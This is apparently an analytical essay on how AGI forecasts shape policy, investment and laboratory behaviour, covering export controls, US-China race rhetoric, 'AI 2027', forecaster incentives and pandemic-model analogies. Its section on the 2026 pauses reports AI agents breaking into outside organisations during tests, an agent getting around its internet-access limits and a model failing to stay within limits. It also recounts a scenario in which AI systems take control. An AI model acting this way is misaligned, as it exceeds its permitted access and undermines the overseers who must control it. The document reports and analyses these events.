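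On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The department said China could use the chips to develop weapons, including nuclear weapons, speed up military decisions, and monitor its own citizens. It did not mention AGI. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

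Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the policy partly to a belief that AGI was coming and that the first country to build it would dominate the others permanently. The article draws on WIRED reporting that traced the controls to a few officials and advisers, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. It also cites a report by Axios, based on January 2025 conversations in which Joe Biden's senior officials said that every move aimed to keep China from reaching AGI first.

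This evidence about motives is second-hand, and the dates only partly support it. Transformer itself reports that senior officials became much more worried about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the first controls. Worry about AGI explains the later rules better. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of closed models (the learned numbers that make up a model) if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Transformer wrongly dates this control to 2022. Such a threshold makes sense only if more compute usually means more capability, so the regulation relied on the same idea as scaling forecasts. This is what MacKenzie calls generic performativity. It went no further because Donald Trump's administration withdrew the rule two days before companies had to start complying.

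The change from Biden to Trump allows a rough comparison between believers in AGI and doubters. Biden's officials, many of whom took AGI seriously, tried to keep chips from China. Under Trump, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and his colleague David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Selling chips to China looks less dangerous if AGI is not imminent. But the two administrations also listened to different companies. Nvidia, which wanted to sell the chips, opposed the controls, while Anthropic wanted them tightened.

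It is also unclear whether the controls slowed AI. Phenomenal World (2025) judges them at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Both could be true if the controls held back Chinese models for some years but also gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia.

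### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The original Manhattan Project grew out of a forecast. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany never came close, and American investigators had largely established this by the end of 1944. The project continued even though the warning that helped start it had proved mistaken, and Joseph Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist who left for that reason.

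AI executives have compared AGI development to the Manhattan Project for years. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch, and OpenAI did not get the money.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published a report whose first recommendation was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The commission did not say how much this would cost or which institution would run it.

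Congress did not act on the proposal in the following year. In November 2025 Trump signed an order for a "Genesis Mission", which he compared in urgency to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to give scientists AI tools and government data. Companies were spending more on AI each year than the Manhattan Project cost in total, even after adjusting for inflation, so a government that wanted faster progress could leave the work to them.

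### "AI 2027" in Washington

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass their makers. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls it speculative science fiction and describes its two endings. In "Slowdown", people put safety first and get a marvellous future. In "Race", the developers press on because they think stopping would mean losing to China, and the AI systems take control.

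Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. The scenario was written as a warning against racing, and its two endings depend on this decision, but Vance gave the argument for racing.

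One interview doesn't show that the scenario changed the vice president's mind in either direction, since he had opposed heavy AI regulation before it appeared. It does show that an official can encounter a forecast without adopting the recommendation that came with it. Readers draw their own conclusions from a prediction of early AGI, and a vice president who already distrusts China will draw different ones from those of a safety researcher.

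### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of having one. An actual race could lead developers to cut corners on safety, or make conflict more likely. Talk of a race could do harm even without one, by making each side see the other's ordinary research as a threat. The American security think tank CNAS (2019) likewise argued that the real danger was the perception of a race, which would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

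Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since made the stronger claim that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him at length on this. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argue that China is not racing towards AGI, and that the real race is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it. A Transformer article based on research he co-wrote repeats his warning that the fiction could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

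For the prophecy to be self-fulfilling in Merton's sense, Americans must wrongly believe that China is racing to AGI and speed up in response. The Chinese government must then notice, become alarmed, and start racing too.

The evidence for the initial error is fairly good. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI. Its latest five-year plan mentions AGI only as something the country will explore ways of developing. Beijing has not gathered the country's compute into one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. Several heads of Chinese AI companies do say they want AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

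Americans have acted in the name of the race with China, but many of them wanted to do the same things anyway. Transformer found that OpenAI invoked China in every proposal it sent to the Trump administration for its AI plan. One proposal was for looser copyright rules for training data, which a company that trains on copyrighted text would want whatever China did. Wang, whose company Scale AI had defence contracts, placed a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

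The evidence is weakest that American behaviour has changed Chinese behaviour. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published a plan whose first line announced a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. In January 2025, days after OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion data centre project, the state-owned Bank of China promised a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in finance for AI companies over five years. This may have been a response, but state banks also finance whatever industries are in the government's plans. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* predicts a more drastic reaction if China comes to believe that Western companies mean to dominate it with AI. American talk of an AI race has been common since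 2017, but Rendall and colleagues still found in October 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the prophecy about the Chinese state has mostly not fulfilled itself so far.

One objection to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that the two countries would be rivals in AI even if nobody used the word "race". China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and treats both as real. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts much of this. He and Stephen Cave wrote in 2018 that the rhetoric also reflects real changes in strategy, and he and Loke call some rivalry inevitable. The disagreement is mainly about what the countries are competing for. Two countries that compete to sell useful software can both do well, and the slower one can catch up. If both believe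 that the first to reach AGI will rule the other permanently, neither can risk falling behind by being careful. Forecasts of AGI can encourage that belief and so turn the first kind of competition into the second.

Talk of a contest with China has had a clearer effect inside the United States, as an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds politicians of both parties insisting that rules must not hamper the country in that contest. In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of the most powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. The governor vetoed the bill but gave different reasons, chiefly that it singled out large models whether or not they were used for anything risky. He signed a milder law the next year. The argument about China may have helped to defeat SB 1047, but the governor's veto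 message isn't evidence that it did.

### Warnings that sped AI up

In February 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky has argued for most of his life that AGI is likely to kill everyone. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

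The claim about DeepMind is well supported. Its co-founder Shane Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". In 2010 he and Demis Hassabis spoke at a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped run, and through it they met Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major investor. Few other investors would have listened to a company that said it was building AGI.

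OpenAI began partly as a reaction to DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. He asked about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email, which became public through a lawsuit, is better evidence than his later essays because he wrote it before he had a company to promote. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace then left to found Anthropic, according to Transformer. Both groups thought AGI was dangerous and distrusted the leading developer, and each added another competitor.

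It is harder to say how much sooner AI advanced because of this. The breakthrough in image recognition that revived neural networks in 2012 came from a university group in Toronto, and Google engineers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation. Neither group was trying to prevent a catastrophe. Gamers paid for the development of the chips. Founders who worried about catastrophe were willing to spend heavily on scale before it was profitable, which probably brought large language models forward by some years. Altman's "more than anyone else" is implausible, and he had an interest in teasing his best-known critic.

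The same worry has sometimes delayed a product. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November set one off anyway. A laboratory founded out of fear of a race can delay its own release, but it then loses the lead that was supposed to give its caution influence.

In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel described another way critics can help what they criticise. He coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product but presents them as bad instead of good. For example, a company says its software can read people's minds, a critic warns that this will enslave them, and nobody asks whether the software works. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* makes a similar argument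 about extinction. It argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes governments want one, which brings the industry investment and weakens the case for regulating it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and also found that doomsday scenarios resemble hype. They borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems it would be nice to have.

This is plausible for some audiences. A general who hears that a machine could defeat any army may well want to own it. But fear can also hurt an industry, as when warnings about genetically modified crops kept most of them out of European fields. The difference may be that people want a frightening technology when they expect to control it and use it against others, but avoid it when they expect to be harmed themselves. Warnings that AI will escape everybody's control should therefore put buyers off,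 unless they hear only the part about its power. Vance's answer to Douthat suggests that some buyers hear only that part.

Vinsel's argument also holds only if the capability is exaggerated. A critic who repeats a true claim about what a system can do is not spreading hype, even if the company likes the publicity. Bareis and colleagues judge that the claims in the papers they reviewed are often unsubstantiated. But they searched for those papers in September 2024, and some capabilities that were speculative then have since appeared in tests and real incidents.

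Warnings have also reached officials who wanted to restrain AI. Bareis and colleagues note that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, repeated to the European Parliament the Center for AI Safety's warning from that spring about the risk of extinction from AI. The Center also helped to write SB 1047. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev worry that such stories narrow the choices governments consider, because stories of catastrophe favor central control and stories of boundless progress favor having no rules. They compared three manifestos, one of which criticizes both camps, but did not study how officials read them. The laws that have passed require reporting and safety plans, so they fit neither story very well.

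### The pauses of 2026

In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading laboratory did, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company the same year.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. In July, OpenAI found that a large group of its AI agents, which it was testing for hacking skills, had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It halted its external hacking evaluations and stopped some riskier training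 for several weeks.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The title echoes a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, so the idea was already in circulation. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to outside evaluation whatever others did. Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment. Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down. Later that month an agent in training at OpenAI got around limits on its internet access, and the company announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

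Forecasts alone can't explain these decisions. The forecasts had been public for years, but the pauses came within weeks of particular break-ins and test results. Amodei's essay can't have caused the August pauses, since it came after them. The laboratories also had ordinary reasons to pause, because a company whose software attacks other companies faces lawsuits and angry customers.

But earlier warnings had prepared the laboratories to respond. In 2023 OpenAI, acting on a forecast, defined levels of danger that no model had yet reached and set out what it would do if one did. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the highest level for hacking, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. The test result set off a response that OpenAI had already agreed to, somewhat as an accepted promise becomes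 a requirement in van Lente's cycle.

Such commitments can also weaken under competition. In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its rivals. Six months later, a break-in led it to pause some work, though its general rule would no longer have done so.

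Governments mostly declined to slow anything down. Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president, and Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" At the end of September he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, and promised never to "stifle" the industry. The European Union had already postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027. The United States and China did agree in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep talking, a modest form of cooperation that commits neither to a slower pace.

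A pause of two weeks, or even several months, at one company may not delay AGI much, because engineers can use the time to prepare the next run and rivals keep working. Measuring the effect would require comparing the laboratories' training schedules from before the incidents with what they did afterwards.

### Why a successful warning looks false

Most scenarios of AI catastrophe include little about how people will react to the scenarios. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička makes this criticism of two papers from 2025, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. Both describe people gradually losing control as AI systems take over work, culture and government. Jedlička objects that the feedback in these accounts only makes matters worse. In both, workers who lose their jobs do not organise, voters do not turn on the politicians responsible, and society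 slides towards disaster. As counterexamples, he cites the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI.

The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance and expect AI-equipped security forces to suppress it. But the general point is sound, because a scenario that leaves out people's reactions will miss some possible outcomes.

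Jedlička proposes distinguishing the technological singularity, the arrival of an AI that transforms everything, from the "social singularity", the upheaval that comes from expecting it. People usually treat the two as one event, although the social singularity can happen first. He reserves the term "social singularity" for reactions strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. These reactions could stop the technology, making the prediction of a singularity self-defeating. They could also fail to stop it, or speed it up.

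The idea allows so many outcomes that it doesn't forecast much, and Jedlička acknowledges this about its timing. The definition also includes success in changing AI's course, so people can apply the label only afterwards. The pauses of 2026 probably don't qualify, because they changed two companies' plans for a while and the pressure came more from what the companies' own systems had done than from public expectation of the singularity.

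If a reaction does prevent a disaster, the people who warned of it will look foolish. Engineers warned, for example, that computers which stored years as two digits would fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Companies and governments spent roughly $300 billion on repairs, very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented. Countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few failures, which gives that conclusion some support. But those countries benefited from software that others had repaired, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the spending was necessary.

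A small calculation shows how the mistake arises. Suppose someone thinks a warning about AI is equally likely to be sound or empty. If it is sound, the chance of a disaster within a year is 30% without precautions and 5% with them. If it is empty, the chance is 1% either way. Companies take the precautions, and the year passes without a disaster. The person should now think the warning 49% likely to have been sound, because a disaster was unlikely in both cases. If they forget about the precautions, they will put it at 41%, and after a few more years without a disaster they will stop listening to such warnings.

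People can avoid the error when they understand the mechanism well enough to work out what would have happened. Chemists warned in the 1970s that certain gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out. NASA scientists later estimated from simulations that two-thirds of the ozone would have gone by 2065 if production had kept growing, so hardly anyone now calls the chemists alarmists.

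Nobody can simulate the AI industry like that. Testers can do something similar on a small scale by running a model in a sealed environment with its safeguards switched off, to see what the safeguards normally prevent. Forecasters can make their warnings easier to check by stating them conditionally. For example, they could warn that companies that let their agents reach the open internet during hacking tests will have break-ins. Even if most companies heed the warning, people can still check it against the companies that ignored it.

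## Is a forecast less credible because it influences its outcome?

Anyone who learns that AGI forecasts have moved money, researchers and governments may trust them less as a result. A prediction that helps its author raise billions of dollars can look more like advertising than evidence. Some sceptics go further and argue that nobody can learn anything about AGI from such forecasts. Their argument runs:

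1. The people who forecast early AGI gain when others believe them.
2. Their forecasts spread because they attract money, whether or not good evidence supports them.
3. If a forecast would have spread even if it were false, the fact that it spread is no evidence that it is true.
4. Therefore AGI forecasts provide no evidence about AGI.

### Where the argument fails

Only some forecasters stand to gain from what they predict. The head of an AI laboratory gains from forecasting an early date, and so does Aschenbrenner, whose fund invests in AI. But Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI, and the researchers who answered the 2023 survey had little to gain from naming any particular year.

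Caution makes sense when a forecaster stands to gain from being believed. In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla raised over $2 billion the next month, but it had no robotaxis on the road by the end of 2020.

The premise about how forecasts spread is also plausible. In *Performative Power in Science*, the philosopher van Basshuysen argues that a forecast's influence depends on how many people it reaches, whether they accept it, and whether it matters to them. A forecast can do well on all three and still be wrong.

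The popularity of AGI forecasts is poor evidence for them, and an investor or minister who knows nothing else about AGI should give it little weight. But this is not grounds for dismissing the forecasts, because forecasters usually give reasons as well as dates, and other people can check the reasons. If Aschenbrenner argues from the growth of compute, anyone can look up how fast compute has grown, and his investments do not affect the answer. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

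An example with invented figures shows how much a forecaster's financial interest should matter. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. A chief executive then announces that it will. The probability that he would announce this is 90% if AGI is that close and 80% if it isn't, because the announcement helps him raise money either way. The investor should raise her estimate only to 22%. An outside laboratory then publishes a test result that is three times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. Her estimate should now rise to 46%, compared with 43% without the executive's announcement. His interest makes his announcement very weak evidence, but it doesn't weaken the test result or give her a reason to go below 20%.

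A sceptic can improve the argument by pointing out that interested parties also influence the evidence. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking of chatbots and released a substantially different version.

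These are good reasons to discount particular scores until someone with no stake in the result has repeated the test. They don't discredit every forecast, because some evidence, such as the number of chips companies have bought, is much harder for a laboratory to manipulate.

### Truth, justification and explanation

Whether a forecast is true, whether the forecaster was justified in making it, and why it came true are separate questions. Suppose a sound bank could not pay out more than a fifth of its deposits in a week. An analyst knows this, and knows from earlier cases that customers withdraw about a third of their deposits when she warns about a bank. She publicly forecasts that this bank will fail within a month. Customers queue for their money, and the bank fails.

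Her forecast came true because she published it. She had correctly worked out how people would react, so she was justified in expecting it to come true, even if publishing it was very wrong.

Suppose a careless colleague had published the same warning because he misread the accounts and thought the bank's loans were worthless. The bank would have failed in the same way, so his forecast would also have been true, but it would have been unjustified. If the loans really had been worthless, the losses would explain the failure better than the warning would.

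Van Basshuysen discusses the worry that a forecast which shaped its own outcome may be "right for the wrong reason". That describes the careless colleague well, but it seems too harsh on the first analyst, who based the forecast partly on the expected run. An AGI forecaster could also influence the outcome and be accurate if she chose a date that would still be right after her forecast had attracted investment. Few forecasters know enough about their readers to do this, which is a better reason to doubt their dates than their influence on the outcome.

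Influential claims can also go unchecked for years. In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies tend to shrink when public debt exceeds 90% of national output. Governments used the finding to justify spending cuts, and other economists published similar results. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, and two co-authors found a spreadsheet error and other flaws. Herndon needed Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet to do this, but he didn't need to know what they stood to gain. After the corrections, average growth in the high-debt cases was 2.2% a year instead of slightly below zero.

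Van Basshuysen uses this case to argue that a forecast's influence is a problem only when it is greater than the quality of the work warrants. This seems right, and it means the most influential AGI forecasts deserve the most checking.

### Sceptics have interests too

If interest and influence were enough to disqualify a forecast, as the sceptical argument implies, nobody could cite experts for the view that AGI is far away either. LeCun has started a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he gains if investors doubt that language models will lead to AGI. Chipmakers that want to sell to China gain if officials think AGI is remote. Lighthill's pessimism about AI may have suited a research council that already wanted to make cuts. Sceptical forecasts can also influence funding.

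A sceptic may reply that she is only waiting for proof, not making a forecast. Fisher and Severini (2025) partly support her in *Making AI Inevitable*, arguing that believers in AGI carry a heavy burden of proof. They trace disputes about AGI to philosophical disagreements over technological change that technical knowledge cannot settle. They write that "transformationalists" and "skeptics" disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate.

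The forecasters Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis have long disagreed about how technology grows. Kurzweil, an inventor, sees exponential growth throughout the history of technology, while Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, sees S-curves that rise steeply and then level off. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so the same data can fit both views.

Expecting growth to stop, as Modis does, also requires an assumption about the future, and that assumption can fail. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, though he described the figure as notional. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at about 92% and still rising.

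Fisher and Severini's argument is persuasive when applied to predictions that span centuries, but weaker when applied to a forecast of AGI by 2032, which depends on certain trends continuing for a few years, not on a law of history. And if AGI means a system that can do most cognitive work, it doesn't matter whether philosophers would call the system intelligent. Fisher and Severini also think believers must show that technology will keep growing exponentially, but if AGI is possible at all, slower progress could also reach it.

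They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be in large part because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This explanation may be right, but it would not show that the believers were wrong.

### RAND on forecasters' independence

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues treat influence as a normal feature of forecasting that can be useful, for example when a shared timeline helps people coordinate safety research. They are more worried that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which could lead them all to make the same mistake.

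This worry is in tension with their judgement that the general move towards earlier AGI dates is a highly robust signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute all show it. Prediction market traders read the surveys, and survey respondents read about the models. Forecasts probably did move earlier because AI improved, but the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it would be if the forecasters had worked independently.

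The reviewers also disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The review covers forecasts about those companies' own future, and the models may well have introduced a slant, or errors that the researchers missed. The disclosure gives readers a good reason to check the review's claims against the sources it cites.

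### How the forecasts have turned out

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, since by most accounts it has not arrived. Old long-range predictions are not encouraging. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that the pace of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (cited by Sarma and colleagues) analysed 95 predictions about AI timelines. They could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from earlier forecasts that had already failed.

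Forecasts of test scores are easier to assess, and many have been far too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began asking forecasters to predict how well AI models would do on several tests. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, they expected the best model to score about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it scored 50%. Steinhardt's predictions and those of the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated. Superforecasters on a site called Hypermind had no AI company to promote, yet they underestimated progress the most. Their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of machine learning researchers had improved.

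But high scores can exaggerate ability. When researchers removed one answer option from each question in a widely used test, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen some of the questions in training. So forecasters may have underestimated progress by less than they underestimated test scores.

Some prominent forecasts of what AI would do outside tests have given dates that were too early. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later this was not true of the software industry as a whole, though he said in October that it was true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. By the end of 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had described AGI as a decade away.

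The AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", reported in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events seemed to be moving about 70–90% as fast as its scenario had predicted. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between about June 2027 and February 2028. This is a good result for a scenario that critics called science fiction, but the group was assessing its own forecast, and the scenario's most dramatic events were still to come.

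*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both groups in a regular survey raised their expectations of AI's impact in the roughly nine months to spring 2026. If forecasters keep revising upward, their earlier forecasts were probably too low, because the direction of a well-informed forecaster's next revision should be unpredictable.

### Why accuracy cannot reveal influence

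A good record shows that forecasters were right, but not whether they helped to cause what they predicted. Suppose economists give a 60% chance of recession on many occasions, and a recession follows 60% of the time. Their forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the record would be the same whether the forecasts had no influence or doubled the chance of recession from 30% to 60%.

Van Basshuysen therefore proposes measuring a forecast's influence by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the forecast, much as Biggs tests for self-fulfilment. Economists might estimate the latter with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of similar countries where nobody published the forecast. But AGI forecasts circulate worldwide, so there are no unaffected countries to compare.

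Amodei's prediction about code raises the same problem inside one company. Anthropic's engineers may have given Claude more work because it was good at programming, or partly because the company's head had publicly said they would. The share of code that Claude writes doesn't show which explanation is right, but comparing Anthropic with similar companies whose leaders made no such prediction might help.

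### Conditions, disclosure and independent checks

Sarma and colleagues observe that a 20% chance of an event is of little use to an official who wants to know whether a decision would change it. They recommend forecasts that depend on stated choices about investment, strategy or diplomacy. For example, a forecaster might give AGI by 2035 a 40% chance if investment keeps growing and 15% if it stops growing. Publishing these figures could influence whether investment grows, but that would not make either figure wrong.

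Such forecasts are easy to misread as estimates of the effect of investment. Investors spend more when research is going well, so AGI may be more likely in futures with high investment partly because good research results led to both. An official considering a subsidy needs an estimate of the extra money's effect, which could be much smaller than the difference between 40% and 15%.

The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a government pause would not refute them. But if the condition fails, nobody can check the dates directly, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in the summer of 2026. Readers may also repeat the dates and forget the condition.

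Disclosing financial interests takes less work than these exercises and achieves less. It helps readers decide how far to trust a forecaster, as in the example of the chief executive, but someone still has to examine the evidence. The FrontierMath case shows that disclosure should cover who paid for a test and who saw the answers, as well as who owns shares.

Independent validation goes further because it can find honest mistakes. In an experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work when they used AI tools from early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved since, but programmers' impressions may still be unreliable. This matters because the AI Futures Project now uses programmers' speed-up from AI as one of three ways to estimate when AI could do all of a laboratory's coding. The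 three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging, but the same people chose and weighted the methods, so outsiders would need to test them.

Sarma and colleagues want researchers to reproduce influential models, vary their assumptions and search for errors, much as Herndon did. They report that nobody has done this systematically even for Biological Anchors, a well-known 2020 model that uses comparisons with the brain to estimate how much compute AGI would need. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But outsiders know less about unreleased models, so they would need access to laboratories' data without depending on the laboratories for money.

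Forecasters can help by saying in advance what would change their minds. One contributor to the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) listed several kinds of evidence, including much faster growth in the length of tasks AI can complete and AI coding revenue approaching the combined income of all software engineers. Revenue is a useful check because customers are less likely than investors to pay for a distant promise, although some companies may buy AI tools because they fear being left behind.

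### Lessons from pandemic models

Epidemiologists met a similar problem in 2020, when a model probably influenced the epidemic it described. On 16 March a team at Imperial College London published projections showing that, under the British government's existing strategy, patients would need far more intensive care beds than hospitals had. Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) report in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* that two days later the government's scientific advisers, who had been offering a range of options, recommended closing schools immediately, and that ministers changed strategy and adopted almost all of the Imperial team's measures within days. Some people may also have reduced their contacts after seeing the projections, though van Basshuysen and colleagues call this more speculative.

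Far fewer people fell ill and died than the team had projected for an epidemic without strict measures, and critics called the model too pessimistic. Van Basshuysen and colleagues reply that those figures were based on a policy the government had abandoned. A fairer test would compare the outcome with the projection for the policies Britain adopted.

Even that test is imperfect, because the effect of a rule depends on how people follow it. Someone who may meet only one person from another household at a time can see the same friend every evening or a different friend each time. A model's projections may influence that choice, and so change how well the rule works. One proposal is to build such reactions into the models. Epidemiologists can estimate these reactions from frequent case counts and from countries with different policies.

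The authors also argue that people should judge a model partly by its effects, as they do a doctor's warning. A doctor may tell a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he keeps smoking, drinking and avoiding exercise. If he changes his habits and lives, nobody thinks the doctor is a bad one. The philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard object that influencing people is never a legitimate purpose for a model, because scientists would be choosing outcomes on the public's behalf.

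Van Basshuysen and colleagues answer part of this objection by calling for "no wishful modelling". People may judge a model's effects afterwards, but modellers should not adjust it to produce the effects they want. The same rule would suit AGI forecasters. Forecasters who name an earlier date than they believe mislead people just as much when they do it to frighten a government as when they do it to raise money.

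People can stop heeding even an honest forecast if they misunderstand its conditions. In the autumn of 2020, British ministers rejected their scientific advisers' call for a short lockdown. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think the controversy over the Imperial projections may have been one of the reasons.
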